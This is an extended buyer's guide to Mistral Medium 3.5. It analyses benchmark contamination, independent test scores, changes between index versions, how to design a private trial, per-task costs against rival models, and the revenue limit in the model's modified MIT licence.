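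The two faults make each other worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix can also supply the arbitrary names that the hidden tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned that Django had introduced an `edit_only` parameter around version 4.1, and the tests required that parameter.

If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no model could honestly score above 83.6%. Mistral's 77.6% is below that limit, so the faulty tests alone do not make it implausible. OpenAI did not test any Mistral model, so its findings do not show how much of Medium 3.5's score depends on memory.

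### What defenders of the test reply

Ofir Press (2026), a co-author of SWE-bench, argues that a test can still be valid when its answers are public. Models scored close to 0% when the benchmark first appeared, although the fixes were already online. If memorizing the fixes were enough, those early models should have done well.

This is a good argument against treating the scores as pure recall. It is weaker against OpenAI's narrower claim that having seen a fix gives an extra advantage to a model that can already work through a large codebase. Early models may have lacked the skill to use the fixes they remembered.

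Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* reports that Opus 4.7 kept its lead over Opus 4.6 when the company excluded tasks that showed signs of memorisation. This supports the ranking of those two models, which probably share much of their training data. It is weaker evidence for rankings of models from different companies, which may have seen the fixes to different degrees.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI had something to gain from dropping the test, because contamination can inflate the scores of its rivals, especially those with open models. But OpenAI also published evidence against its own GPT-5.2, so this possible motive is a poor reason to dismiss the audit.

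### Scores and successors in late 2026

By May 2026 the highest reported score was 93.9%, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Verified*. On 1 September, Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. Only four tasks separate the first of these from the third, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. Medium 3.5 ranks 72nd of the 88 entries. Qwen 3.8 27B, a newer model, scored 86.0%. It is the same size as the model that tied with Medium 3.5 in April.

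Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers found faulty. Either it has memorized many of the original fixes, or newer models are good at guessing what the tests require, or the reviewers overestimated how much the faults matter. In any of these cases, the benchmark can no longer rank the best models, though it can still separate models as far apart as Medium 3.5 and Opus 5.

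OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, for much the same reasons as before, and withdrew the recommendation.

No single test has replaced SWE-Bench Verified. SWE-bench now has a version with 300 tasks in nine programming languages, which matters to teams that don't work in Python. In May 2026 the SWE-bench researchers also released ProgramBench, in which models write whole programs from scratch. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* is closer to a senior engineer's work. It has 100 tasks, half of them private, and also checks whether new code follows the project's conventions. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 39.3% by this stricter standard and 61.8% by the basic one, so even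 the best models still have plenty of room to improve.

### How to read a coding score

1. Check the exact name of the test and whether the score covers all of it. SWE-Bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and a tester's own selection of tasks give different numbers for the same model.
2. Trace the figure to the developer or to a tester who ran the model. Ignore it if the trail ends at a news report, as with the 88.7% for GPT-5.5.
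3. Convert percentages into tasks. On a test of 500, one point is five tasks. If two models disagree on 100 tasks, a lead of fewer than about 20 may be luck.
4. Look for the harness, the number of attempts, the reasoning effort and the token limits. If the developer doesn't state them, rely on a tester who ran all the candidates in the same way.
5. Ask whether the model could have seen the answers, and whether the best scores are already so close together that the test no longer separates them.
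6. Try the model on about 50 bugs that your own team has already fixed in private code, using the harness you intend to deploy. Keep the tests hidden from the model, and have an engineer read the patches that fail as well as those that pass. With 50 tasks the standard error is still six or seven points, so choose the cheaper model if the results are close.

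## Checking the model on independent tests beyond bug fixing

Few buyers want a model only to fix Python bugs, and Medium 3.5 performs less consistently on tests of broader work than on the coding test.

### Customer service and web research

In its launch announcement, Mistral AI gave one other agent score, 91.4% on τ³-Telecom. The τ tests come from Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. The model acts as a support employee, and a second language model plays the customer. The agent has a written company policy and tools for looking up and changing records, but it has to ask the customer what they want. At the end, software checks whether everything is in the correct state, so an agent that changes the wrong contract fails even if the conversation was friendly.

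In the telecom version, the customer must also take steps, such as switching off flight mode on a phone, so the agent has to give instructions, wait for the result and adapt. The banking version adds a large collection of internal documents, which the agent must search for the rules that apply to the case.

Mistral's chart covered four τ³ tests (Telecom, Airline, Retail and Banking), and The Decoder read it as showing the model leading in telecom but trailing Claude by a wide margin in banking. Artificial Analysis independently measured 94.2% on the older τ²-Telecom, which supports the telecom score. But in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced that test with τ³-Banking because the harder scenarios better separated the strongest models. The banking result is therefore more informative than the telecom one for a buyer also considering Claude.

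Early Banking scores may have been slightly too low. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted a newer version of the test and reported that more reliable grading raised scores a little. The earlier grading would have affected Claude as well, so it is unlikely to explain a large gap.

The chart's sixth test, BrowseComp, covers web research. OpenAI designed its questions to have short answers that are easy to check but hard to find, often because the clues lie on several pages. In the text of its announcement and model card, Mistral highlights only Telecom and SWE-Bench Verified. Companies usually put their best results in the text, so a team that needs an agent for web research or banking should run its own tests before relying on this model.

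### Finance, law and the command line

Vals AI published a broader evaluation on 1 May 2026, with reasoning turned on and the same settings as its bug-fixing test. Medium 3.5 scored 52.77% on the Vals Index, which combines tests of professional work and weights them by the size of each sector in the US economy. It ranked 32nd of 46 models and 10th of the 18 with open weights.

Three days earlier, Vals AI (2026) had ranked Qwen3.6-27B 22nd. This small Chinese model tied with Medium 3.5 on bug fixing but ranked about ten places above it on a wider range of work.

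Compared with Mistral's own Large 3, the new model was much better at agent tasks and worse at law.

| Test | Large 3 | Medium 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (a financial analyst's research, done with tools) | 18.1% | 46.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks on a command line) | 9.0% | 30.3% |
| Case Law v2 (questions about court decisions) | 61.4% | 44.2% |

Some of the gains come from reasoning rather than newer training, because Medium 3.5 had its reasoning on and Large 3 answers without a reasoning phase. Vals AI flagged the 17-point drop in Case Law but did not explain it. Medium 3.5 may not be an upgrade for a law firm that uses Large 3 to read judgments.

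Two Mistral models had just scored 17 points apart on Case Law when Vals AI removed the test from its index on 4 May, saying that it had become saturated and no longer usefully separated models. The gap still deserves attention from anyone choosing between the two.

The model's page at Vals AI later showed an index score of 34.71%, 18 points lower, with the same settings. The drop most likely came from a change of tests. According to Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026), the 4 May update also added Vibe Code Bench, in which models build complete applications, and gave it half the coding weight. New versions of Finance Agent and Terminal-Bench followed on 13 May and 27 May, respectively. In August, Vals AI replaced much of the index, dropping SWE-Bench Verified and adding harder private tests.

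The removal of Case Law cannot have caused the fall. Law had a weight of 0.3 out of a total of 3.7, so without it the original score becomes

(52.77 × 3.7 − 44.2 × 0.3) / 3.4 ≈ 53.5%.

That is slightly higher than before, so the added and revised tests are the likely explanation. This is an inference, because Vals AI does not say which version of the index produced the 34.71%.

The May and November 2026 versions of the index use different sets of tests, so comparing scores between them can lead to a bad decision. Mistral Large 4, the successor to Medium 3.5, scores 54.35% in the index of 25 November, which looks like almost no progress in half a year next to the 52.77% from May. The November table does not include Medium 3.5.

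### From 39 to 5 on Artificial Analysis' index

The same problem is worse with the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, probably the figure buyers will see most often. Design for Online reproduced a score of 39.2 for Medium 3.5 in early May. By December, Artificial Analysis listed the model at 5. The company had revised the index several times between those dates. Each row of this table compares models on only one version.

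| Index version | Medium 3.5 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0, in use at launch | 39 | Small 4: 27 |
| 4.1, from June | 30 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 44; Claude Opus 4.8: 56 |
| 4.3 | 15 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731: 35; GPT-6 Astra: 53 |
| 4.3.2 | 14 | Large 4 Preview: 38; DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 39 |
| 5, from October | 5 | Small 4: 4; Large 4 (high): 26; Claude Fable 5.2: 65 |

The figure for Small 4 in the first row comes from Dataconomy's *Mistral Small 4 (Reasoning)* (2026), which also drew on Artificial Analysis. The 30 in the second row comes from Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Medium 3.5とo3*, which also gives an estimated score of 30 for o3, OpenAI's reasoning model from April 2025.

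In version 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed three tests that had supplied almost 9 of Medium 3.5's 14 points, which explains most of its fall to 5. SciCode, a test of scientific programming, had a weight of 10% in version 4.3, so the model's score of 40% added 4 points. Its score of 69% on reasoning over long documents, with a weight of 5%, added about 3.5. GDPval-AA, a comparison of finished office work, added a little over 1.

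Medium 3.5 itself did not get worse. It scored 39.6% on SciCode in the launch results and 40% in Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) vs. Mistral Medium 3.5*, published months later. The preview of Large 4, a newer model, lost points in the same way. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reported a score of 38 for it on version 4.3.2, and it now has 25.

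The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka records the date and version of every index score in his online gallery of models. He warns that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models (Raschka, 2026). Anyone who finds an index score in a news report should check its version before comparing it with other scores.

Medium 3.5's score of 5 is just above the median of 4 that Artificial Analysis gives for comparable open models. Its lead over Small 4 has shrunk from 12 points to 1, but version 5 is so hard that both models fail most of it, so it cannot rank them or show that they are now equally good. The launch results are more useful for choosing between the two, while version 5 is better for judging how far both are behind current models.

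The individual test scores are more useful than the total. They come from Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Mistral Medium 3.5*, which compares Medium 3.5 with an open mixture-of-experts model released three months later. The DeepSeek model uses 13 billion parameters per token, about a tenth as many as Medium 3.5.

| Test | Medium 3.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 |
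|---|---|---|
| Long documents (AA-LCR) | 69% | 80% |
| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 40% | 50% |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench-AA) | 6% | 54% |
| Professional questions about long PDFs (GDP.pdf) | 3% | 11% |
| Hard command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 0% | 12% |
| Research-level physics (CritPt) | 0% | 17% |
| Factual knowledge, from −100 to 100 (AA-Omniscience) | −37 | −14 |

The model's 6% on AutomationBench-AA should worry anyone impressed by its telecom score. The telecom test measures a much narrower skill, handling one company's telephone customers with a fixed set of tools. AutomationBench-AA has 657 private tasks covering finance, sales, support and other office work in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Salesforce and Jira. The agent has to discover which functions each program offers and use them in the right order. It earns partial credit for each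 objective it completes, but a single forbidden action reduces the whole task's score to zero.

Medium 3.5 did poorly on factual knowledge, scoring −37 on AA-Omniscience. The test adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and gives zero for declining to answer. The model therefore gave 37 more wrong answers than right ones per 100 questions, whereas refusing every question would have scored 0. Applications that need facts should supply the model with documents, since it did better on long texts.

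On GDPval-AA, in which AI judges compare pairs of finished office work, Medium 3.5 was rated 875, against the 1,000 that Artificial Analysis set for human work. On a standard Elo scale, the kind used in chess, that 125-point gap means the judges would pick the model's work over the human's about one time in three. DeepSeek V4 Flash was rated 1,468.

### Languages other than English

Artificial Analysis says its Intelligence Index is mostly in English and that it tests other languages separately. That is a serious gap for a European model whose card advertises support for dozens of languages. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) tested more than 50 models in 30 languages to see whether they command a language or only write it fluently. All three work at RWS TrainAI, part of a large translation company.

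In the first task, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. Professional linguists wrote the sentences around features that English lacks, such as Finnish vowel harmony, and kept those that current models found hardest. In the second, the model translates an English text into another language and back again. A panel of AI judges from three providers compares the two English versions, and the researchers checked the panel against professional translators. A close match between the English versions does not guarantee that the translation into the other language is good, but the method avoids relying on a judge that may know that language no better than the model does.

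Most models did little better than chance on grammar. The researchers measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect judgement and 0 for guessing, and the best model reached 0.36. A model that catches 25 of 50 faulty sentences and wrongly flags 8 of 50 correct ones would score about 0.36. As in this example, the models tended to accept bad sentences more often than they rejected good ones. Everyday mistakes should be easier to catch, because the linguists deliberately chose hard cases.

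Translation quality had a correlation of 0.86, on a logarithmic scale, with the amount of text in each language on the web. German makes up about 6% of the web collection the researchers used, Polish 2% and Finnish under 0.4%. A company that works in Finnish therefore has more reason to test Medium 3.5 in its own language than one that works in German.

In *M-GATE*, turning reasoning on reliably improved translation, but it had less effect on spotting errors and made some models worse at it. Teams that want Medium 3.5 to proofread should test it with reasoning effort set to "none" and to "high" before paying for the longer output.

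### A trial with 100 tasks of your own

A public test can rule out a model, but it doesn't measure how well the model handles one company's documents and customers. A small team can test that in a few days with a trial of 100 tasks.

You can draw the tasks at random from recent work, so that the easy and dull ones are included in their usual proportions. Before any model sees a task, you write down what an acceptable answer must contain. You then run every task with Medium 3.5 at "none", with Medium 3.5 at "high", and with the model you use now, using the sampling settings each maker recommends and leaving enough output tokens for the reasoning trace. If grading an answer takes three minutes, the 300 answers will take 15 hours.

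The graders should not know which model or setting produced an answer, so someone else should remove the reasoning traces, replace the model names with codes and shuffle the answers. Two people should grade the same 30 answers independently at the start. If they disagree on more than about three, the criteria are too vague and need rewriting.

An AI judge can save time, but it may favour answers from its own model family. Artificial Analysis reduces this bias in one of its office-work tests by splitting the grading among three judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each check always goes to the same judge so that results stay comparable. A small team can do the same and compare the judges' verdicts with a person's on the first 30 answers.

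As with the bug-fixing scores, only tasks that one configuration passes and the other fails affect the comparison. If these make up a share d of n tasks, luck typically shifts the gap between the two success rates by √(d/n). A gap of about 2√(d/n) is unlikely to be luck. A real difference must be about 2.8√(d/n) to have an 80% chance of being detected. The following figures assume that d is 30%.

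| Tasks | Gap that is unlikely to be luck | Real difference the trial would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 points | 22 points |
| 100 | 11 points | 15 points |
| 200 | 8 points | 11 points |
| 400 | 5 points | 8 points |

Suppose the model succeeds on 74 of 100 tasks with reasoning set to "high" and on 62 with it set to "none". Both settings succeed on 53 tasks, only "high" succeeds on 21, and only "none" succeeds on 9. The settings differ on 21 + 9 = 30 tasks, so luck alone would typically produce a gap of √30, or about 5.5 tasks. The actual lead of 12 is slightly more than twice that, so reasoning probably helps. A lead of 5 tasks would have been too small to show whether it does. Reliably detecting a real difference of 5 percentage points takes about 940 tasks.

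It is best to decide before the trial which comparison matters most, because three configurations make three pairs, and checking all of them raises the risk of at least one false alarm from 5% to as much as 15%.

With only 25 tasks of one kind, the trial would reliably detect a benefit from "high" on that kind only if the difference were about 31 points or more. A smaller difference is a reason to collect more tasks of that kind and test those before changing the setting.

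## Working out what a task costs compared with rival models

A trial like this also shows what each answer costs, because the API reports how many tokens it used. For every million tokens, Mistral charges $1.50 when Medium 3.5 reads them and $7.50 when it writes them. Artificial Analysis lists a 90% discount on cached input, repeated text that the provider has already processed, which brings its price down to $0.15. The token cost of a task is therefore

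(new input × $1.50 + cached input × $0.15 + output × $7.50) / 1,000,000.

A coding job in which the agent reads 2 million tokens and writes 40,000 costs $3.30 on Medium 3.5 without caching, with $3.00 for input and $0.30 for output. At Medium 3's price of $0.40 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens, the same job would cost $0.88. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $3 and $15, so the job would cost $6.60 on that model.

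Mistral's price advantage over Anthropic shrank in a year. When Medium 3 came out in May 2025, Willison compared it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which already cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A job on Medium 3 cost 13% of what the same job cost on Anthropic's model, while on Medium 3.5 it cost half.

Medium 3.5's dense design probably explains much of its price. Large 3 uses about a third as many parameters per token, and Mistral AI's *Pricing* lists it at $0.50 for input and $1.50 for output. That input price is a third of Medium 3.5's.

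The table compares these prices with those of Chinese open models in July 2026, three months after the launch. The Chinese prices come from LLMBase, a reseller that runs models in Europe, except the price of DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, which comes from Willison's *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”*.

| Model | Input, per million | Output, per million | Coding job, no caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $6.60 |
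| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.80 | $3.60 | $3.74 |
| Medium 3.5 | $1.50 | $7.50 | $3.30 |
| GLM 5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $2.98 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | $0.95 | $4.00 | $2.06 |
| Medium 3 | $0.40 | $2.00 | $0.88 |
| MiniMax M3 | $0.40 | $1.40 | $0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | $0.14 | $0.27 | $0.29 |

GLM 5.2's output costs 41% less than Medium 3.5's, but the whole job costs only 10% less because input accounts for nearly all of the cost.

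### Why agents spend most of the money on input

An agent's harness sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. Suppose the coding job takes 40 calls, and the first prompt contains 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and code. On each call, the model writes about 1,000 tokens and its tools return about 500, so the prompt grows to about 80,000 tokens by the last call. The prompts average about 50,000 tokens, so over the whole job the model reads about 2 million tokens and writes only 40,000.

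Artificial Analysis' test run of Medium 3.5 shows the same pattern on a larger scale. The model processed 2.93 billion input tokens and generated 55.2 million output tokens, a ratio of 53 to 1. At list price without caching, the input would cost about $4,395 and the output $414. Input would account for 91% of the bill, even though each output token costs five times as much.

The tests are long enough to explain this. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* allows an agent up to 500 turns on a single task in AA-Briefcase, a test of office projects. Another test, GDP.pdf, gives the model the full text of long documents and repeats every task five times.

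Mistral Medium 3.5 used 55.2 million output tokens, fewer than the median of 63.8 million for comparable open models, so verbosity doesn't explain its higher cost. The median prices for those models are $0.30 for input and $0.80 for output, and the coding job would cost $0.63 at those prices.

Many comparison sites combine the prices into one blended figure, which hides how much input an agent uses. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* assumes seven cached tokens and two new input tokens for every output token. For Medium 3.5 that gives

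0.7 × $0.15 + 0.2 × $1.50 + 0.1 × $7.50 ≈ $1.16 per million tokens.

Output makes up 65% of this figure. A blended price may suit a chat application with long replies, but your own token counts give a better estimate for an agent.

### What caching saves

Most of an agent's input is repeated text. In the 40-call example, only about 80,000 of the 2 million input tokens are new, so up to 96% could come from the cache. The following calculation assumes a cached share of 90%, which is not a measured rate.

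| | No caching | Nine tenths of input cached (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding job, Medium 3.5 | $3.30 | $0.87 |
| Coding job, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $6.60 | $1.89 |
| Artificial Analysis' run of Medium 3.5 | $4,809 | $1,249 |

The coding job on Medium 3.5 costs $0.27 less for every additional ten percentage points of input that come from the cache. With 50% of the input cached, the job would still cost $1.95.

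Anthropic also takes 90% off cached input, but it charges extra to store text in the cache. For Sonnet 4.6, storing text costs $3.75 per million tokens for five minutes or $6 for an hour. The table uses the five-minute price for all new input.

Mistral gives the discount only when the beginning of a prompt matches that of one it recently processed. Mistral AI's *Prompt caching* advises developers to send the same `prompt_cache_key`, such as a conversation number, with related requests. This makes a match more likely but does not guarantee it. The cache works in blocks of 64 tokens, so prompts under 64 tokens never qualify.

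Small changes near the start of a prompt can be expensive. If an application puts the current time in its opening instructions, nothing after the time can be read from the cache. Changing the reasoning effort halfway through a job, or replacing the earlier conversation with a summary, may have the same effect. Developers can check the `cached_tokens` figure in each response. If it stays at zero through a long conversation, something near the beginning of the prompt usually keeps changing.

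Mistral AI takes 50% off for batch processing, in which the customer sends many requests together and waits for the results. This brings Medium 3.5 down to $0.75 and $3.75. Anthropic offers the same discount, so Sonnet 4.6 in a batch costs $1.50 and $7.50, the same as Medium 3.5 at its normal price. Batching suits jobs such as sorting documents overnight, but agents benefit less because each step has to wait for the result of the last.

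Built-in tools cost extra. Mistral charges $30 per 1,000 calls, or three cents each, for web searches and for running code through its own agent service. If all 40 steps of the coding job ran code through that service, the tool calls would cost $1.20, more than the $0.87 for the tokens. A harness that runs the commands on the developer's own machine avoids this charge.

### Measured cost per test task

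Artificial Analysis also publishes the average cost of a task in its Intelligence Index, calculated from each model's actual token counts and typical cache hit rate. It compares Mistral's models as follows.

| Model | Cost per task | Index score (version 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Small 4 | $0.04 | 4 |
| Medium 3.5 | $1.04 | 5 |
| Large 4 (medium) | $1.41 | 23 |
| Large 4 (high) | $2.06 | 26 |
| Large 4 Preview | $4.21 | 25 |

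Token prices can be a poor guide to the cost of a task, as Large 4 shows. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* lists prices of $0.70 for input and $2.10 for output, less than half Medium 3.5's. Yet at medium reasoning effort, Large 4 costs 36% more per task. With similar cache hit rates, it must use roughly three to five times as many tokens. It also takes 11.3 minutes per task, compared with 4.9 for Medium 3.5.

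The opposite happens with Small 4. Its input price is a tenth of Medium 3.5's, but its cost per task is only one twenty-sixth, so it must also use fewer tokens. It may work more efficiently, or it may stop sooner without finishing. Both models fail most of this index, so neither cost is a good guide to the cost of tasks they can complete.

The $1.04 is a weighted average. Counting repeats, the index has 6,252 attempts, and nearly half of them are short factual questions with a combined weight of only 15%. Dividing the $4,809 list-price bill by all the attempts gives $0.77, even though that bill leaves out the caching discount. The published figure is higher because the long agent tasks cost more and have more weight. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the measure in June, it described it as the total cost divided by the number of tasks, so the June figures may not be comparable with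 later ones.

Token prices are also an imperfect comparison because each developer splits text into tokens differently. The same source file may count as more tokens on one model than on another. The coding job above doesn't account for this, since it assumes 2 million tokens for every model. If you add up the actual bills from your own trial, the totals will include the effect.

### Cost per successful task

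A failed attempt costs money too. Suppose an attempt costs c in tokens, a person spends an amount r checking the result, and the model succeeds on a share p of the tasks. For n tasks you pay n × (c + r) and get n × p successes, so

cost per successful task = (c + r) / p.

This comparison uses Vals AI's bug-fixing success rates, 66.4% for Medium 3.5 and 77.4% for Sonnet 4.6. It assumes that both models use the token counts of the coding job, with nine tenths of the input cached where the table lists caching.

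| Cost per successful task | Medium 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens only, no caching | $4.97 | $8.53 |
| Tokens only, with caching | $1.31 | $2.44 |
| With caching and a $10 review | $16.37 | $15.36 |

If a review takes ten minutes of an engineer's time at $60 an hour, it costs $10, which is enough to make Sonnet cheaper per success despite its higher token price. The two models break even when a review costs about $5.30. Caching lowers that break-even point because it cuts the difference in token cost from $3.30 per attempt to about $1.

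The formula omits the cost of dealing with unsolved tasks. On 100 bugs, Sonnet would fix 11 more than Medium 3.5 and cost $102 more in tokens with caching. If an engineer has to fix whatever the model cannot, Sonnet is worth the extra money when each of those fixes costs more than about $9, as it will for most software teams. Medium 3.5's lower price matters more when software can check the work and a failure does little harm, such as when filling in database fields that a later step validates.

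### Half of Sonnet's price, several times that of cheap Chinese models

By Mistral's own figures, Medium 3.5 fixed bugs about as well as Sonnet 4.6 for half the money. Customers could also leave Mistral's API and host the model themselves.

Sonnet's lead was larger in independent testing, which weakens this argument. Medium 3.5 cost half as much as Sonnet, but Anthropic also sold a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, at $1 for input and $5 for output. The coding job cost $2.20 on Haiku, a third less than on Medium 3.5.

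Buyers who wanted extra guarantees also might not have got Medium 3.5 for half the price of Sonnet 4.6. Mistral offers Enterprise APIs for selected models, charging 75% more for service guarantees, higher usage limits and control over the region where data is processed. If Medium 3.5 is one of those models, its price rises to about $2.63 and $13.13. Amazon's cloud charged $3.30 and $16.50 for Sonnet 4.6 when the customer restricted processing to a region, so Medium 3.5 would have been only about 20% cheaper, though Mistral's package includes more than the choice of region.

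Critics compared Medium 3.5 with Chinese models instead. MiniMax M3 cost about a quarter as much for the coding job, and DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 cost less than a tenth as much. Willison thought the DeepSeek model might offer the best value of any model at the time. Not every Chinese model was that much cheaper. GLM 5.2 cost only slightly less than Medium 3.5 for input-heavy work, and the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro cost more than Medium 3.5 at LLMBase.

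European hosting was not a strong reason to pay more for Medium 3.5. LLMBase, which promised that no data would leave Europe, sold Chinese models as well as Medium 3.5. By August 2026 Mistral also offered GLM 5.2 through its API at $1.40 and $4.40, below the price of its own model. Medium 3.5 still had an advantage for organisations that wanted a model developed in Europe, or whose rules excluded Chinese ones.

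By late November the price was harder to justify. The next table uses current prices from Artificial Analysis' *Prompt Caching* and again assumes that 90% of the input is cached.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Job, no caching | Job, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $4.40 | $1.08 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $4.40 | $1.16 |
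| Medium 3.5 | $1.50 | $0.15 | $7.50 | $3.30 | $0.87 |
| GLM-5.3 | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 | $2.98 | $0.92 |
| Large 4 | $0.70 | $0.07 | $2.10 | $1.48 | $0.35 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | $0.50 | $0.10 | $3.00 | $1.12 | $0.40 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 | $0.65 | $0.12 |

Anthropic had cut the price of Sonnet, its middle model, by a third, so Medium 3.5 was now a quarter cheaper than Sonnet without caching and about a fifth cheaper with caching. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5* advertises caching savings of up to 90%, while Artificial Analysis lists 95%. At 90%, the cached job on Sonnet would cost $1.26.

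The discount on cached input can change how the models rank on cost. GLM-5.3 is cheaper than Medium 3.5 without caching but slightly more expensive with it, because its developer, Z.ai, takes only 81% off. DeepSeek takes 98% off, so its V4.1 Flash goes from about five times cheaper than Medium 3.5 without caching to about seven times cheaper with it. Flash also scored far higher on the same version of the Intelligence Index. When a rival is both cheaper and better, Medium 3.5 doesn't come out ahead at any success rate or review cost, unless it does unusually well on the buyer's own tasks.

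Large 4 is less clearly a bargain. The table assumes that both Mistral models use the same number of tokens, but Artificial Analysis found that Large 4 uses several times as many as Medium 3.5 on hard tasks. A customer who switches should expect better results and possibly a larger bill.

### Where to rent the model

Mistral's own API was the standard place to use Medium 3.5. Other companies also offered it, at prices that the tracker ModelCompare collected.

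| Provider | Input | Output | Coding job, no caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | $1.50 | $7.50 | $3.30 |
| OpenRouter | $1.50 | $7.50 | $3.30 |
| Kilo Gateway | $1.50 | $7.50 | $3.30 |
| Cortecs | $1.53 | $7.84 | $3.37 |
| AI/ML API | $1.59 | $7.93 | $3.50 |
| Scaleway | $1.68 | $8.41 | $3.70 |
| evroc | $1.73 | $6.90 | $3.74 |

ModelCompare lists the European cloud companies Scaleway and evroc as more expensive than Mistral for input. evroc charges less for output, but it is cheaper overall only when a task produces more than about 38 output tokens for every 100 input tokens, and coding agents produce far fewer.

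None of these companies undercut Mistral on a typical agent job. Open weights often lead to more price competition. In late November, for example, hosts charged from $0.098 to $1.20 per million input tokens for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The cost of serving a dense model leaves less room for discounts, and the licence's exception for large companies may also have deterred some hosts. Scaleway sold V4.1 Flash for $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.09 per million output tokens, so a customer there could run the coding job for $1.48 instead of the $3.70 it cost with Medium 3.5, without changing supplier.

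NVIDIA hosted Medium 3.5 from launch, on endpoints that Mistral AI described as intended for prototyping. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-medium-3-5-128b* documents this hosted version. NVIDIA also packaged the model as a NIM, a ready-made container that customers run on their own or rented GPUs. With a NIM, the main expense is the hardware, and the cost per token depends on how heavily the customer uses it.

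On 21 July 2026, Microsoft and Mistral (2026) announced that Medium 3.5 was available in Microsoft Foundry, a service for building AI applications, and in Copilot Studio, where companies create their own agents. The announcement also covered Azure Local, which runs Microsoft's cloud software on a customer's premises, even without an outside connection. They promised "predictable, cost-efficient scaling" but gave no token prices. A company that already buys from Microsoft may avoid a new contract and a security review by getting the model there, but it would still need to check the price and output limit in its own Azure account before comparing costs.

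## Reading the licence and Mistral's disclosures on training and safety

A company that runs Medium 3.5 on its own hardware pays Mistral nothing per token, but it needs permission to use the weights. Mistral gives that permission free to companies below a revenue limit. Companies above the limit have to negotiate a licence or use a hosted version.

### What the licence permits

Mistral calls Medium 3.5's licence a Modified MIT License, a name it had already used for Devstral 2 in December 2025. The Devstral 2 text, Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), shows how such a licence works. Medium 3.5's own LICENSE file, which is about the same length, is the one that binds its users, and its details may differ.

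The ordinary MIT licence is a short, permissive software licence. Mistral's version also lets people use, copy, modify, publish, distribute and sell the model, as long as they keep the attribution and permission notices. The permission has no end date. Mistral gives no warranty and accepts no liability.

The modification is a revenue limit. A company has no rights under the licence if its "global consolidated monthly revenue" was above $20 million in the preceding month. Such a company may not test the weights or use them for research. It can ask Mistral for a commercial licence, which Mistral may refuse, or use Mistral's hosted services.

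A limit of $20 million a month is $240 million a year, but NVIDIA's training guide gives the limit for Medium 3.5 as $20 million a year. Mistral AI's model card mentions only "exceptions for companies with large revenue". NVIDIA may have confused months with years, but any company with annual revenue between the two limits should check the LICENSE file before downloading the weights.

A monthly test can also catch seasonal businesses. A retailer that earns $10 million in most months but $40 million in both November and December has annual revenue of $180 million. Under the Devstral 2 terms it would lose its rights every December and January.

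The limit also covers modified versions, whoever made them, so a large company can't avoid it by fine-tuning the model (training it further on its own data) or by downloading someone else's compressed copy. A few weeks after Medium 3.5's release, Hugging Face listed 13 fine-tuned and 34 compressed versions.

The licence is less clear about hosting. A company below the limit may sell copies of the model, and nothing in the text forbids it to sell access. However, a large customer that sends requests to a small host might itself count as a user of the model. The customer never holds the weights, which suggests that it needs no licence, but the only hosted services the text makes available to large companies are Mistral's own. A large customer should ask the host to show that Mistral has agreed to the arrangement.

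Getting the model from a big supplier may not remove the limit either. NVIDIA describes Medium 3.5 as ready for commercial use, but the same page refers users to the Modified MIT licence.

### Other licences for comparison

Large 3 and Small 4 use the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no revenue limit. Apache 2.0 also includes an explicit patent licence, which Devstral 2's licence lacks.

The term "modified MIT" has no fixed meaning. *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”* (Willison, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot used it for a much milder condition than Mistral's in its Kimi K2 models. Moonshot dropped the name when it tightened the terms for Kimi K3.

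| Licence | Models | Extra terms for large companies |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Large 3, Small 4 | None |
| Mistral's Modified MIT | Devstral 2 | Above $20 million in monthly revenue, no rights without a separate licence |
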